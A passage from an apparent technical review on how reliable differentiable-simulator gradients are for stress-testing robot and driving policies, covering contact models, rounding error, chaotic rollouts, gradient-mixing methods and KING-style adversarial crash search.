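A failure search isn't a fit to data, so none of the three cases matches it exactly. But the harmless case depended on a target that the same truncated solver produced, and a tester pushing a robot toward a fall has no such target. The safest course is to use the program derivative, or to increase the number of sweeps until the gradient stops changing.

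### Rounding errors over long rollouts

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, to about 7 significant digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision. Simulators on graphics cards commonly use single precision. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in both precisions on the spring chain, with eight sweeps per step. The two versions agreed closely for the first 40 steps. The cosine between them was 0.79 at 80 steps, 0.64 at 160, and 0.48 at 320. On different hardware, it was 0.65 at 160 steps and 0.25 at 320. The loss, however, differed by at most about 0.02%.

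The team found the cause with two further runs. When they simulated the motion in double precision and used single precision only to calculate the derivative, the cosine stayed above 0.999. When they did the reverse, the cosine fell almost exactly as before, so the error came from rounding in the simulated motion. By step 80, the single-precision positions were off by about one part in ten thousand, which barely affected the loss but changed the gradient's direction.

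The chain's sensitivity to its stiffnesses varied by only a factor of 15 over 300 steps, so watching for gradients that suddenly grow very large, as engineers often do, would not have helped here.

The number of steps at which precision becomes a problem depends on the system, so a tester has to repeat the comparison on the system being tested. In another test by the same team, with different settings and four sweeps per step, the cosine was still 0.9998 at 320 steps. A Waymax rollout also has 80 steps, but its vehicle equations contain no stiff springs, so the value of 0.79 is weak evidence about precision in Waymax.

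### A bouncing ball with the wrong sign

The time steps themselves caused no trouble in the spring chain, but they can when there are collisions, as a constructed example shows. A ball starts at position 0.05 and moves to the right at speed 1. It bounces off a wall at position 1 without losing speed, and the simulation stops at time 2. The ball reaches the wall at time 0.95 and travels back for the remaining 1.05, so it ends at −0.05. If it starts 0.01 further to the right, it hits the wall 0.01 earlier and ends 0.01 further to the left. The derivative of the final position with respect to the starting position is therefore −1.

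Now suppose a simulator uses a time step of 0.1 and reverses the ball's velocity at the end of the first step that takes it past the wall. After ten steps the ball is at 1.05. The simulator reverses its velocity, and ten more steps bring it back to 0.05. With x as the starting position, the final position is x + 1 − 1 = x, so the derivative is +1. A ball that starts 0.01 further to the right goes 0.01 further past the wall and ends 0.01 further to the right.

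The usual way to check a derivative is to shift the input slightly, rerun the simulation and divide the change in the outcome by the shift. This is a finite-difference check. Its result here depends on the size of the shift:

| Shift of the start | Estimated derivative |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1 |
| 0.01 | +1 |
| 0.06 | −2.33 |
| 0.1 | −1 |
| 0.23 | −0.74 |
| 0.5 | −1 |

With a shift of 0.01, the check confirms a derivative of +1, which is correct for the program but has the wrong sign for the overall slope of −1. As the start moves to the right, the simulated final position follows a sawtooth. It rises with slope +1 for a distance of 0.1, then drops by 0.2 when the bounce moves to an earlier time step. The check can detect the overall slope only if the shift spans at least one tooth.

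A smaller time step doesn't fix this. With a step of 0.01, the final position is wrong by at most 0.02, but the derivative is still +1. Paulus and colleagues also found that the gradient kept the wrong sign at every step size when they simulated a point mass bouncing off a surface. They point out that a simulated path can converge to the true path while its gradient converges to the wrong value.

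A tester searching for a first collision in Waymax can avoid this problem, because the score can stop at the moment of contact. The problem matters for robots that walk, grasp or push things, since their failures often come after many contacts.

### Correcting the time of impact

One remedy is to work out when the collision happened within the time step. The simulator divides the overlap by the approach speed to find how long ago the bodies collided, moves them back by that time, applies the bounce, and simulates the rest of the step. In the example, the overlap of 0.05 and the speed of 1 put the impact at time 0.95. The ball then finishes the step at 0.95 instead of 1.05 and ends at −0.05, and the derivative is −1, the correct value.

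This correction is exact only if the gap closes at a constant rate. Dutta and Dey (2026), in *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation*, worked out the error when it doesn't. For two rounded bodies that move in a plane without rotating, the relative error in the derivative of the impact time is approximately

ε = v s sin β tan β / (r₁ + r₂)

where v is the relative speed, s is the time from the true impact to the end of the step, β is the angle between the direction of motion and a head-on collision, and r₁ and r₂ are the radii of curvature at the point of contact. With v = 2 m/s, s = 5 milliseconds and radii that add up to 10 cm, the error is about 0.1% at 5 degrees, 7% at 45 degrees and 56% at 80 degrees.

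In their simulations, a small disc struck a fixed ellipse at 2 m/s with a time step of 10 milliseconds. The error in the gradient of the disc's later position was 0.03% for a nearly head-on collision, 18% at 40 degrees, and close to 100% at 60 degrees and above. At 85 degrees, the simulator missed the collision in 38 of 50 trials because the overlap began and ended within a single time step. A missed collision is worse for a tester than a bad gradient because the failure never appears in the rollout.

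Dutta and Dey's repair searches for the exact moment of contact and then differentiates the condition that the two surfaces touch. If g(t, θ) is the gap at time t, the impact time t* satisfies g(t*, θ) = 0, and so

dt*/dθ = −(∂g/∂θ) / (∂g/∂t)

The resulting gradients matched their reference values almost to the limit of double precision. A second test used a pinball task, in which gradient descent chooses when and how fast a flipper should swing to send a ball to a target. With exact gradients, gradient descent found the best control for all 20 targets. With the simple correction, it never got the ball within a millimetre of a target, and the median miss was 7.2 cm. Accounting for the flipper's rotation cut the median miss to 0.12 cm, but those runs still did not converge to the best control.

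The method currently handles only ellipsoids, so a tester would have to approximate a robot's feet or a gripper's fingers with them. It also can't prevent the derivative from growing without limit as a collision gets closer to a graze and ∂g/∂t approaches zero.

### Contact as a stiff spring

Many robot simulators, including MuJoCo, let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap. This penalty method replaces the sudden bounce with a brief, smooth one, so the gradient does approach the correct value as the time step shrinks, but one still has to find out how small the step must be.

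Suppose the wall in the bouncing-ball example is a spring with a stiffness of 50 and the ball has a mass of 1. With exact integration, the ball ends at 0.39 and the derivative is −1. With a time step of 0.1 and a standard integration method (semi-implicit Euler), the ball ends at 0.40, but the derivative is −2.19. A finite-difference check with a small shift would again match the program's derivative, so a tester would overestimate the effect of the starting position by a factor of about two.

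Paulus and colleagues found that this error grows with the stiffness of the contact, the speed of the impact and the length of the time step. When they threw simple shapes onto a surface in MJX with stiff contacts, the default 2-millisecond step was too long, and the gradients fluctuated wildly. Their modified version, DiffMJX, adjusts the step length during the simulation. It computes each step with two methods of different accuracy, and if the results differ too much, it repeats the calculation with a shorter step. In a test with a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time.

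They also had to fix the collision code. For example, MJX treats a cylinder lying flat on a plane as a separate case from a tilted one, and switching between such cases disturbed the gradient. DiffMJX blends the cases smoothly for several pairs of simple shapes, but not yet for collisions between detailed meshes.

Variable steps make it hard to predict how long a rollout will take to compute. When the team fitted the side length of a 10 cm cube to recordings of real tosses, they had to abandon runs that started from a guess of 14 cm, because the simulated cube overlapped the table so deeply that the forces became enormous and the steps tiny. Looser error tolerances later allowed such runs to finish. A failure search could have the same problem, because it is designed to find violent collisions.

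Making the contacts softer instead also gives smooth gradients at ordinary step sizes, but a policy may then behave quite differently once contacts are realistic. In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, jump, fight and dance at three levels of contact stiffness, then ran the policies in MuJoCo. The robot fell in all 20 trials after training with the softest contacts, in 16 of 20 at the middle level, and in none at the stiffest. A tester who softens contacts to get better gradients risks finding failures that occur only with soft contacts, or missing failures that occur with realistic ones.

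### Sticking, sliding and lifting off

Complementarity methods require that the gap between two bodies and the contact force both be zero or greater, and that at least one of them be zero. This formulation rules out bodies sinking into each other or pushing on each other across a gap. With friction, each contact point is in one of three modes: apart, sticking or sliding. The simulator solves for the forces and modes together and differentiates the solution with the modes held fixed.

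The resulting derivative is exact, but it describes only changes within the current mode. If a robot's foot is sticking to the floor, the equations for its contact force don't contain the friction coefficient. The derivative of the rollout with respect to friction at that foot is therefore zero, even if slightly less friction would make the robot slip and fall.

*DiffContact* (Kim, Oh et al., 2026) keeps the hard contact law in the simulation and relaxes it only in the backward pass. For a single frictionless contact, let b be the vertical velocity the foot would have without a contact force (negative means into the floor), f the scaled contact force, and u = f + b the resulting velocity. Hard contact requires f × u = 0. When b = −1, the force is 1, the foot stays still, and the derivative of u with respect to b is 0. If the backward pass uses f × u = 0.1 instead, the derivative is about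 0.08, which gives an optimizer a signal that pulling the foot upwards would eventually lift it. As the 0.1 shrinks toward zero, the derivative approaches its exact value of 0.

Kim and colleagues relax the friction law as well, so that the gradient also points toward sliding. They compared three kinds of gradient on simple tasks in which an optimizer had to move a one-kilogram point mass to a target. With the exact gradient, the optimizer failed to lift the mass off the ground, to move it sideways along the ground, or to use friction as a brake. With only the vertical condition relaxed, it solved the lifting task, and with the full relaxation it solved all three. The researchers also used the full relaxation to train a four-legged robot to trot. Training took under two minutes of computing time, and the policy worked on the real robot without further training.

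Paulus and colleagues use a similar trick for bodies that are not touching yet. Their "contacts from distance" add small forces across the gap in the backward pass only, so a billiard ball that misses its target still receives a gradient pointing toward the target. They report that this works poorly for grasping, because the artificial forces from all parts of the hand add up and push the object away.

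Both methods deliberately return a gradient that is not the derivative of the rollout. As with a surrogate in the backward pass, this is acceptable in a failure search because the rollout itself is unchanged. But the gradient is not acceptable as a measurement, for example of how strongly an outcome depends on friction, because it describes the relaxed contact law and its value depends on how much relaxation someone chose.

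### Averaging over nearby contacts

A correct gradient through a stiff contact may still change sharply if the foot lands a centimetre to one side. Aditya and colleagues deal with this by averaging. Whenever a contact force exceeds 400 newtons, more than the robot's weight, their simulator makes ten copies of the state. It shifts the position and velocity of the foot at random in each copy, typically by about 1 cm and 2 cm/s, and simulates all ten for two control steps. The rollout then continues from the average of the ten states, and the gradient is the average of the ten gradients. Because this happens only at hard contacts, it takes much less computation than averaging over the whole rollout.

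The averaged gradients varied less from one simulated environment to another, and training succeeded with stiff contacts where the same method without averaging stalled. Averaging requires extra memory and computation and adds several settings to tune. Larger shifts give smoother gradients but describe the original contact less accurately.

Because the rollout continues from an average of ten states, it is no longer an ordinary run of the simulator. If a foot slips in some of those states and holds in others, the average may put it in a position it would not reach either way. Testers therefore need to turn the averaging off and rerun any failure found this way.

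Averaging also can't correct a derivative that is wrong everywhere. Aditya and colleagues note that their method needs continuous contact forces, because averaged derivatives generally miss the effect of a jump. The bouncing-ball simulator returns a derivative of +1 for almost every starting position, so averaging over any number of them also gives +1.

### A checking procedure

Shu and colleagues propose a checklist for people who publish differentiable simulators, and most of it is equally useful to testers. It begins with a record of which derivative the simulator is meant to compute, how many solver iterations it runs, how it treats contact, and whether the backward pass uses the same contact law as the forward pass. The record should describe the settings used in the actual tests, because a gradient verified with 200 solver sweeps may be wrong with four.

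The next step is a finite-difference check of the whole closed loop, including the policy and any renderer. There is no need to test every scenario parameter separately. The tester can pick a random direction d in parameter space, run the simulation at φ + hd and φ − hd, and compare

[J(φ + hd) − J(φ − hd)] / 2h

with the component of the gradient along d. Each direction takes two rollouts, so ten directions take 20, whether there are 12 parameters or 1,280. This check also exposes gradients that stop partway through the loop, such as the direct-path gradient in the two-car example, which has the wrong sign for the initial gap.

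A tester should try a wide range of shifts h. For a smooth, well-scaled score, the most accurate shift is about 0.000006 in double precision and 0.005 in single precision. Using the double-precision shift in single precision can cause an error of about 2% from rounding alone. Larger shifts are less accurate for smooth functions but can reveal a sawtooth, so the tester should continue up to the size of change that the search will make. If the estimate settles at one value for small shifts and a different one for large shifts, the gradient poorly predicts the effect of the larger changes.

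A simulator's gradient can disagree with finite differences even when the code has no bug. To help tell whether there is a bug, Shu and colleagues released a small Python package called gradcheck, which takes a simulator's loss, its gradient and which derivative the gradient is supposed to be. They ran it on one time step of the spring chain with four solver sweeps. One engine's gradient, which was meant to be the equation derivative, matched an independent calculation of that derivative almost perfectly, so the engine's code was correct. But the gradient differed by 47% from the derivative at the fully converged solution, and its cosine similarity with finite differences of the program was only 0.18. Another engine returned the program derivative, which agreed with finite differences to within two parts in ten million.

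After that, the tester can vary the numerical settings one at a time. If doubling the solver sweeps changes the gradient, the solver has not converged far enough. If double precision changes it, the rollout is too long for single precision. If a shorter time step changes it, the original step is too long to simulate the physics accurately. A gradient that doesn't change with a shorter time step can still be wrong, since the bouncing-ball simulator returns +1 at any step size. So it's worth testing contacts on a small case with a known answer, such as a ball thrown at a wall, using the same engine and contact settings as the real tests.

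All these checks should include scenarios close to failure. Gentle scenarios have softer contacts and smaller forces, so a gradient that is accurate in them may be inaccurate in a fall. If there are only a few scenario parameters, the tester can skip the backward pass and use finite differences instead. Paulus and colleagues find that these work well in practice for fewer than about ten parameters.

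The last check on the list is to compare the gradient with a search that uses no gradients. In the gradcheck example, Shu and colleagues compared each gradient with a simple evolutionary search on 20 random problems. The equation derivative lost every time. The program derivative won every time when each gradient step counted as two simulations, but it took 11 seconds, while the evolutionary search took 3. When they let the evolutionary search run more simulations to match the gradient's actual computing time, the program derivative still won on 19 of the 20 problems.

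A tester can keep checking the gradient during the search without running extra rollouts, by comparing the change in score that the gradient predicts for each step with the actual change in the next rollout. In the bouncing-ball simulator, the gradient predicts that moving the start by 0.1 will raise the final position by 0.1, but in the next rollout the final position falls by 0.1. A single mismatch may only mean that the step was too long, but if mismatches persist as the steps get shorter, the tester should stop and recheck the gradient before trusting a search that has found nothing.

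## When a correct derivative misleads the tester

A simulator can pass every check in the previous section and still return a gradient that is useless to a tester. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to a scenario, but a failure search makes larger changes, which can have completely different effects. This commonly happens when the outcome changes abruptly, when small differences grow chaotically over a long rollout, or when the outcome does not respond to changes near the current scenario.

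### Abrupt changes in outcome

Two almost identical scenarios can have different outcomes: in one the car stops just in time, and in the other it brakes a moment too late and crashes. Simulators and testers often replace this jump in outcome with a steep but continuous curve so that a derivative exists. Suh and colleagues show that this can cause what they call empirical bias, in which the gradients from different rollouts are very similar but far from the true average.

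A constructed example shows how. Suppose a drone faces a gust whose strength x, in standardized units, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The drone's policy fails whenever x exceeds 0.3, which happens in about 38% of rollouts. If the mean gust strength rises, the failure rate rises by 0.38 per unit, which is the height of the bell curve at 0.3. (The two numbers are close only by coincidence.) To get a derivative from each rollout, the tester replaces the jump from 0 (safe) to 1 (failure) with a sigmoid of width 0.001:

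f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 0.3) / 0.001))

The slope of this curve is 250 at x = 0.3 but about 0.05 at a distance of ten widths. The average slope over all gusts is still 0.38, so the first-order gradient is correct on average. But almost all of that average comes from gusts within five widths of the switch, between 0.295 and 0.305. Only 0.38% of rollouts have such a gust, so a batch of 100 has a 68% chance of containing none.

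Batches without such a gust give an average gradient of about 0.005, and their individual gradients barely vary, so the estimate looks precise. The other 32% of batches give about 1.2 on average, roughly three times the true value. The tester would need about 44,000 rollouts to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true value. The zeroth-order estimate gives 0.38 with a typical error of 0.06 from 100 rollouts.

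Suh and colleagues define empirical bias with three numbers, β, Δ and S. With probability at least 1 − β, a gradient sample belongs to a group whose average is at least Δ from the true average and whose members are all within S of the group's average, so the samples look consistent but are wrong. In the drone example, the rollouts more than ten widths from the switch form such a group, with β = 0.008, Δ = 0.38 and S = 0.05. The true variance of a single gradient is about 63, but the variance within most batches is close to zero.

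If the outcome jumps instantaneously from one value to another, every gradient is exactly zero and more rollouts don't help. Suh and colleagues give friction as an example, because the friction force changes abruptly when an object starts to slide. Geometry can have the same effect, since a thrown ball either clears the corner of a wall or bounces off it. In one of their tasks, an optimizer had to push an object along the top of a box. First-order gradients made the fastest progress at first, but they contained no information about the edge, and performance quickly got worse once the object slid off.

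The symptom is a batch where the outcomes vary much more than the gradients would predict. If the jump is in the score, the tester can use a wider sigmoid. In the drone example, a width of 0.1 changes the average gradient only from 0.381 to 0.376 and reduces the typical error of a 100-rollout estimate to about 0.07. If the jump is in the physics, the tester can switch to zeroth-order gradients.

### Footholds at the edge of a stone

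In *Terrain-Grounded Imagination*, Heyrman and Hutter (2026) measured how far a gradient remains valid around such a jump. They trained a humanoid robot to walk on stairs, gaps and stepping stones, using a learned, differentiable model of the robot's motion. They then moved each component of the robot's first action by 0.05 and compared the resulting change in the predicted return, the sum of future rewards, with the gradient of that return.

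The median cosine between the two was 0.98 on flat ground but 0.48 on stepping stones. With a step size one tenth as large, it stayed above 0.80 on every terrain. The gradient was therefore mostly correct for very small changes, but a slightly larger change could move a foot off the edge of a stone and cause a fall.

Their remedy is to stop the gradient whenever a foot lands with too little support and let a second network estimate the return from that point on. This reduced falls from 2.6% to 1.0% of test episodes. It also changed the objective that the gradient describes. In rollouts with a poorly supported landing, the new gradient's predictions had a cosine of 0.91 with changes in its own objective, but only 0.19 with changes in the full return. A tester should be wary of copying this method. The fall comes after the bad landing, so the search would depend on a network's estimate of what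 happens next in the situations where the tester most needs the simulator.

### Chaotic growth over long rollouts

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain why long rollouts can make gradients unusable even when the simulator has no jumps. The derivative of a late state with respect to an early one is the product of the matrices A(t) from the first section, one for each step. If each step multiplies a small displacement by 1.1, 80 steps multiply it by about 2,000, while a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks it to almost nothing.

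A gradient can grow large without becoming misleading. In the two-car example, the policy overcorrects, so the gap swings back and forth by increasing amounts. The derivative of the gap with respect to the lead car's slowdown is −2.5 after three seconds, about −20 after 13 seconds and about +54 after 18 seconds. But because the equations are linear, the derivative at any given time is the same for every slowdown and stays accurate for large changes, at least until the cars touch.

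In a chaotic system, which must be nonlinear, the derivative differs greatly between nearby scenarios, so the derivative from one rollout contains almost no information about the overall trend. *PIPPS* (2019), a paper on policy training, identifies the growth of this variance as the real problem. Clipping, which limits the length of the gradient, prevents huge steps but doesn't help if the direction is random.

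Metz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a shallow bowl covered in ripples:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

At x = 5, the bowl has a slope of 0.1. With w = 100, the ripples add a slope between about −3.2 and +3.2. If a tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to x, the ripples average out, but individual first-order gradients have a standard deviation of about 2.25. Zeroth-order estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.4, because the ripples barely change the height of the curve. Doubling w doubles the standard deviation of the first-order gradients but leaves that of the zeroth-order estimates almost unchanged.

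Suh and colleagues prove a bound with the same implication. If the absolute value of the score never exceeds B, the variance of a zeroth-order estimate from N rollouts with p scenario parameters is at most B²p / (Nσ²). This bound doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives, so it holds even when the dynamics are chaotic. It does grow with the number of parameters, which is the weakness of zeroth-order gradients described in the first section.

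### Measurements of gradient growth

Metz and colleagues tested the argument on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in the Brax physics engine, using a policy that chose actions partly at random. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially as they lengthened the rollouts, even though the score averaged over many random runs changed smoothly. The growth largely disappeared when they made the policy's initial weights 100 times smaller. Whether a tester can use gradients therefore depends on the policy as well as the physics.

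Repeated collisions can have a similar effect. Shu and colleagues launched their chain of masses and springs at a wall, changed the launch speed by about one part in a million between runs, and measured how much the gradients varied. With one wall, the chain bounced once and the spread of the gradients stayed about the same for the rest of the simulation. With a second wall behind it, the chain kept bouncing, and the spread grew about seventy-fold between 40 and 1,300 steps, doubling roughly every 200 steps. They caution that this doesn't prove the system is chaotic, because they didn't measure how fast nearby trajectories separate.

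A few rollouts can then dominate a batch's average gradient. In *Trust What Repeats*, Dang and Edelkamp (2026) examined a policy that makes a humanoid robot imitate recorded human movements. They calculated gradients through a learned world model, shifted the robot's actions slightly along each gradient, and compared the predicted change in return with the actual change in a physics simulator. About 0.2% of the rollouts had gradients more than 30 times longer than the median, and these accounted for 13% of the total gradient length. The table shows the median share of the predicted change that occurred in the simulator, and how often the simulator's change had the predicted sign.

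| Gradient length, relative to the median | Change in the simulator | Change in the world model | Correct sign in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 to 3 | 89% | 99% | 98% |
| 3 to 10 | 45% | 87% | 88% |
| 10 to 30 | 7% | 22% | 72% |
| Above 30 | 0% | 3% | 60% |

When the gradient was between 3 and 10 times the median length, most of the error came from the world model, which responded roughly as its gradient predicted but differently from the simulator. Above 10 times the median, the gradient failed to predict even the world model's response. An exact simulator would remove the world model's error, but its gradient could still fail to predict its response. An unusually long gradient is therefore poor evidence that a scenario is unusually sensitive.

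Dang and Edelkamp improved training by limiting the size of each rollout's gradient to 10 times the batch median. Unlike ordinary clipping of the whole batch's gradient, this stops a few extreme rollouts from setting the direction for all the others. A tester who follows the gradient of a single rollout has no others to compare it with, so they first need to simulate a few slightly altered copies of the scenario.

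Another common remedy is to shorten the stretch that the gradient covers. Metz and colleagues found no settings that could train the Ant policy with gradients through all 400 steps of a rollout, even with gradient clipping. Training succeeded when they interrupted the gradient at regular intervals, but only for a narrow range of interval lengths. In a failure search, however, such interruptions hide delayed effects, as in the two-car example.

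### Flat regions and zero gradients

In another experiment, Shu and colleagues launched the chain toward a wall at 60 speeds and scored each run by the energy of its contact with the wall. The five slowest launches never reached the wall during the simulation, so their derivative was exactly zero. The derivative was correct, since a slightly faster launch would still not have reached the wall.

A zero gradient is no evidence of safety, because a gradient measures how the score changes with the scenario, not how dangerous the scenario is. If a tester scores rollouts by collision force, a car that passes a pedestrian at 20 metres and one that passes at two centimetres both get a score and gradient of zero. A yes-or-no crash score also has a zero gradient inside a region where every rollout crashes. Even a smooth score has a zero gradient at the most dangerous scenario, because no small change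 makes it worse. The tester has to check the score itself and, if the score is yes-or-no, also a continuous measure such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.

Attackers use gradients to find small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from one conference that appeared to stop these attacks, and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too large or small to use. The classifiers were still vulnerable to attacks designed to work around these gradients.

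The comparison with a gradient-free search from the previous section can reveal such problems, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a similar check for classifiers. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a classifier can pass the usual checks and still appear robust only because its gradients are poor. Similarly, a policy may still have failures when both the gradient-based and gradient-free searches find none.

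Random noise helps in a flat region only if some samples cross the region's edge. If the mean gust strength in the drone example is −2.7, three standard deviations below the threshold, only 0.135% of rollouts fail. About 87% of batches of 100 rollouts then contain no failures, and in those batches both the first-order and the zeroth-order gradients are zero. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 3 increases the share of failures to 16%, which is enough for the zeroth-order gradient to point in the right direction.

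Zeroth-order methods can also move into a flat region and stay there. *Zero Collapse* (2026) used them to train bidding policies in a simulated auction where only bids above a threshold win. At two of the three learning rates tested, every policy improved at first and then collapsed to a reward near zero.

The most direct fix is to use a score that changes even when the policy is far from failing, such as the distance between two cars. If no such score is available, a broader search has to find a promising area before gradients can help. *Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective* (2022) combines Bayesian optimization, which chooses new points based on all earlier results, with gradient steps near each chosen point. The combination outperformed several global search and gradient-based methods in simulations with rigid and soft objects.

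### Mixing first- and zeroth-order gradients

Since each kind of gradient works well where the other does badly, several methods combine them. With g₁ for the first-order and g₀ for the zeroth-order estimate, the combined gradient is

g = α g₁ + (1 − α) g₀

The simplest rule, inverse-variance weighting, sets α = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁), where V₀ and V₁ are the variances of the two estimates. If the estimates are independent and correct on average, this choice gives the lowest possible variance. It handles chaos well because a chaotic rollout makes V₁ large and α small.

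The rule for setting α fails under empirical bias because the variance measured in a batch can be far below the true variance. In the drone example, V₀ is about 0.35 and the true V₁ is about 63, so α should be about 0.006. But a typical batch has no gust near the switch, so the measured V₁ is almost zero. The rule then sets α close to 1 and returns a gradient close to zero.

Suh and colleagues add a safeguard that compares the two estimates. Let B be the distance between g₁ and g₀, ε the uncertainty in g₀, and γ the largest error the user will accept. Their method minimizes the variance under the condition

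ε + αB ≤ γ

If ε is a valid bound, the error of the combined gradient stays within γ. In the drone example, B is 0.38. With ε = 0.12 (two standard errors, for illustration) and γ = 0.2, the condition lowers α to 0.21, which makes the combined gradient 0.30. If ε is larger than γ, the method uses only the zeroth-order gradient.

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) object that zeroth-order gradients are too noisy for this comparison, so the method needs many rollouts and a different γ for each task. Their alternative, Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG), checks whether the gradients vary enough to explain the variation in the scores. It uses inverse-variance weighting only if

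V₁ + ε₁ ≥ 2(1 − c) V(f) / σ² − 2 |ḡ₁|²

Here V₁ is the measured variance of the first-order gradients, ε₁ allows for error in V₁, V(f) is the variance of the scores, and ḡ₁ is the average first-order gradient. The constant c, normally 0.3, sets how far the score may depart from a quadratic function. If the condition fails, the method uses only the zeroth-order gradient.

The last term accounts for a constant slope. In the two-car example, every gradient is −2.5, so V₁ is zero. With σ = 1, the variance of the scores is 6.25, and the right-hand side is 8.75 − 12.5 = −3.75. The condition holds, so the method correctly accepts the first-order gradient. In the drone example, the variance of the outcomes is 0.236. In a typical batch with no gust near the switch, the left-hand side is about zero and the right-hand side is 0.33, so the method rejects the first-order gradient.

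The table shows typical results for the drone example, where the correct answer is 0.38.

| Estimate from 100 rollouts | No gust near the switch (68% of batches) | At least one (32% of batches) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Near 0 | About 1.2 on average |
| Zeroth-order | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | Near 0 | 0.38 |
| With the safeguard, γ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| DDCG | 0.38 | 0.38 |

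DDCG can detect a jump only if some rollouts in the batch fall on each side of it. If the mean gust strength is −2.7, most batches contain no failures, so the scores and gradients both have a variance of about zero. The condition then holds, and the combined gradient is zero. This seriously limits DDCG's use in testing, since testers are often looking for rare failures.

### Whether bias or variance matters more

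Onoda and colleagues repeated the experiments of Suh and colleagues with both methods. In a task where an optimizer throws a ball past a wall, inverse-variance weighting gave first-order gradients too much weight near the collision, while the safeguard and DDCG both reduced that weight. With 10 samples instead of 1,000, the safeguard stopped using first-order gradients altogether, even where they were accurate, while DDCG continued to use them. In a friction task and a tennis task, optimization stalled with first-order gradients and with inverse-variance weighting, but kept improving with the safeguard and with DDCG.

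In a pushing task, one block had to push another to a target through a spring-like contact. First-order gradients worked better with a soft spring. The team expected abrupt contacts to bias these gradients when the spring was 100 times stiffer, but both methods produced weights close to those from inverse-variance weighting. The stiff contact had made the gradients noisy but not biased.

The safeguard needed values of γ between 0.005 and 100 million across these tasks, while DDCG worked with any c from 0.1 to 0.9. DDCG's test also scales better. For a linear score with d parameters, the safeguard's comparison needs about (d + 1)/2 times as many rollouts as DDCG's test to reach the same relative precision. For the 160 scenario parameters in the first section's four-car example, that is about 80 times as many.

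The team then tried three standard robot tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, hopping on one leg, and walking with the Ant robot. They made the contacts 10 times stiffer for Ant and 50 times stiffer for the hopper to make abrupt changes more likely. For these tasks they used a version of inverse-variance weighting that calculates a separate weight for each time step and action component. This version produced the best policies for Ant and the hopper, without any test for jumps. The safeguard did no better than ordinary inverse-variance weighting, even after they tried values of γ from 10 to one million.

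Onoda and colleagues conclude that, on these tasks, variance was a bigger obstacle than bias from abrupt changes. The safeguard should have helped if bias were the main problem, so its failure supports this conclusion. But they didn't test DDCG on the robot tasks, and the safeguard relies on noisy zeroth-order gradients, which could have hidden some benefit. Shu and colleagues add that the success of variance reduction doesn't show that chaos caused the variance.

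### What carries over to failure search

Nearly all of this evidence comes from policy training, but the formulas for mixing gradients stay the same when the noise is in the scenario parameters. Separate weights for each time step could also help when those parameters are another car's actions. A disturbance near the end of a rollout has little time to grow, so its first-order gradient may be reliable even if the gradient for an early disturbance is not.

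The finding that variance matters more than bias is less likely to carry over to stress-testing. Rewards in the standard robot tasks add up over many steps, so one abrupt contact often changes the total only a little. A yes-or-no failure score, as in the drone example, can change only by jumping from one value to the other. Scoring rollouts by the smallest distance between two cars gives a continuous score, which is closer to the conditions of the robot experiments, at least until the first contact.

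Failure searches also visit different scenarios than training does, because a policy in training usually learns to avoid falls and collisions, while a tester looks for them. Metz and colleagues note that systems such as rigid bodies are often well behaved in some regions, for example where nothing touches, but that optimization tends to move toward unstable regions. In Heyrman and Hutter's experiments, about one rollout in eight contained a landing with too little support, so the gradient was reliable in most rollouts. A search for falls would produce many more such landings, so the tester needs to repeat the comparison with zeroth-order gradients during the search.

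Averaging over noise can hide the failures a tester is looking for. Suh and colleagues list robust solutions as an advantage of this averaging. In one of their tasks, a ball has to hit a pivoting bar as effectively as possible, and the best hits are right next to a complete miss. The averaged score keeps the optimizer away from the miss, but a tester wants to find it. If a policy fails only when a parameter falls within a range of 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 1 will produce that failure in at most 0.4% of rollouts, which barely changes the average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, centered on the range, produces it in 38%. A tester can start with wide noise to get out of flat regions and narrow it as the scores get closer to failure.

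## Searching for a crash with gradients

A gradient search for a crash starts from an ordinary traffic scene and changes it little by little until the policy collides with something. The tester works through these steps:

1. Take a recorded or simulated scenario in which the policy drives safely.
2. Define a score that falls smoothly as a collision gets closer.
3. Add penalties for implausible behavior by other road users, such as driving off the road.
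4. Run the policy in closed loop, so that it can react to every change.
5. Adjust the scenario parameters along the gradient of the total score and return to step 4, stopping at the first collision or when the computing budget runs out.
6. Discard the failure if no competent driver could have avoided it.

The last step matters because a search guided only by the score tends toward situations where a crash is unavoidable. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, reacts after one second and can brake at 7 m/s². It needs about 31 metres to stop. If another car stops across its lane 40 metres ahead, the policy can avoid it by braking, but at 25 metres braking alone is not enough. If the search lowers the score by reducing this distance, nothing in the score makes it stop at 30 metres rather than 10. Stopping at the first collision makes the search less likely to push the scenario far beyond what the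 policy could handle.

### How KING scores a scenario

The best-documented example of this procedure is KING, the 2022 method by Hanselmann and colleagues. The scenario parameters are the throttle and steering of up to four adversarial cars at each of 80 time steps, or 640 numbers in total. Each step lasts a quarter of a second. A bicycle model, similar to the one in Waymax, turns these actions into motion. The search minimizes

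C = minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ d(ego, i, t) − λ min(D, τ) + γ G

The first term averages the distance between the ego car and each adversary i over all T time steps, then takes the lowest of these averages. Using only the closest adversary keeps the whole group from converging on the ego car.

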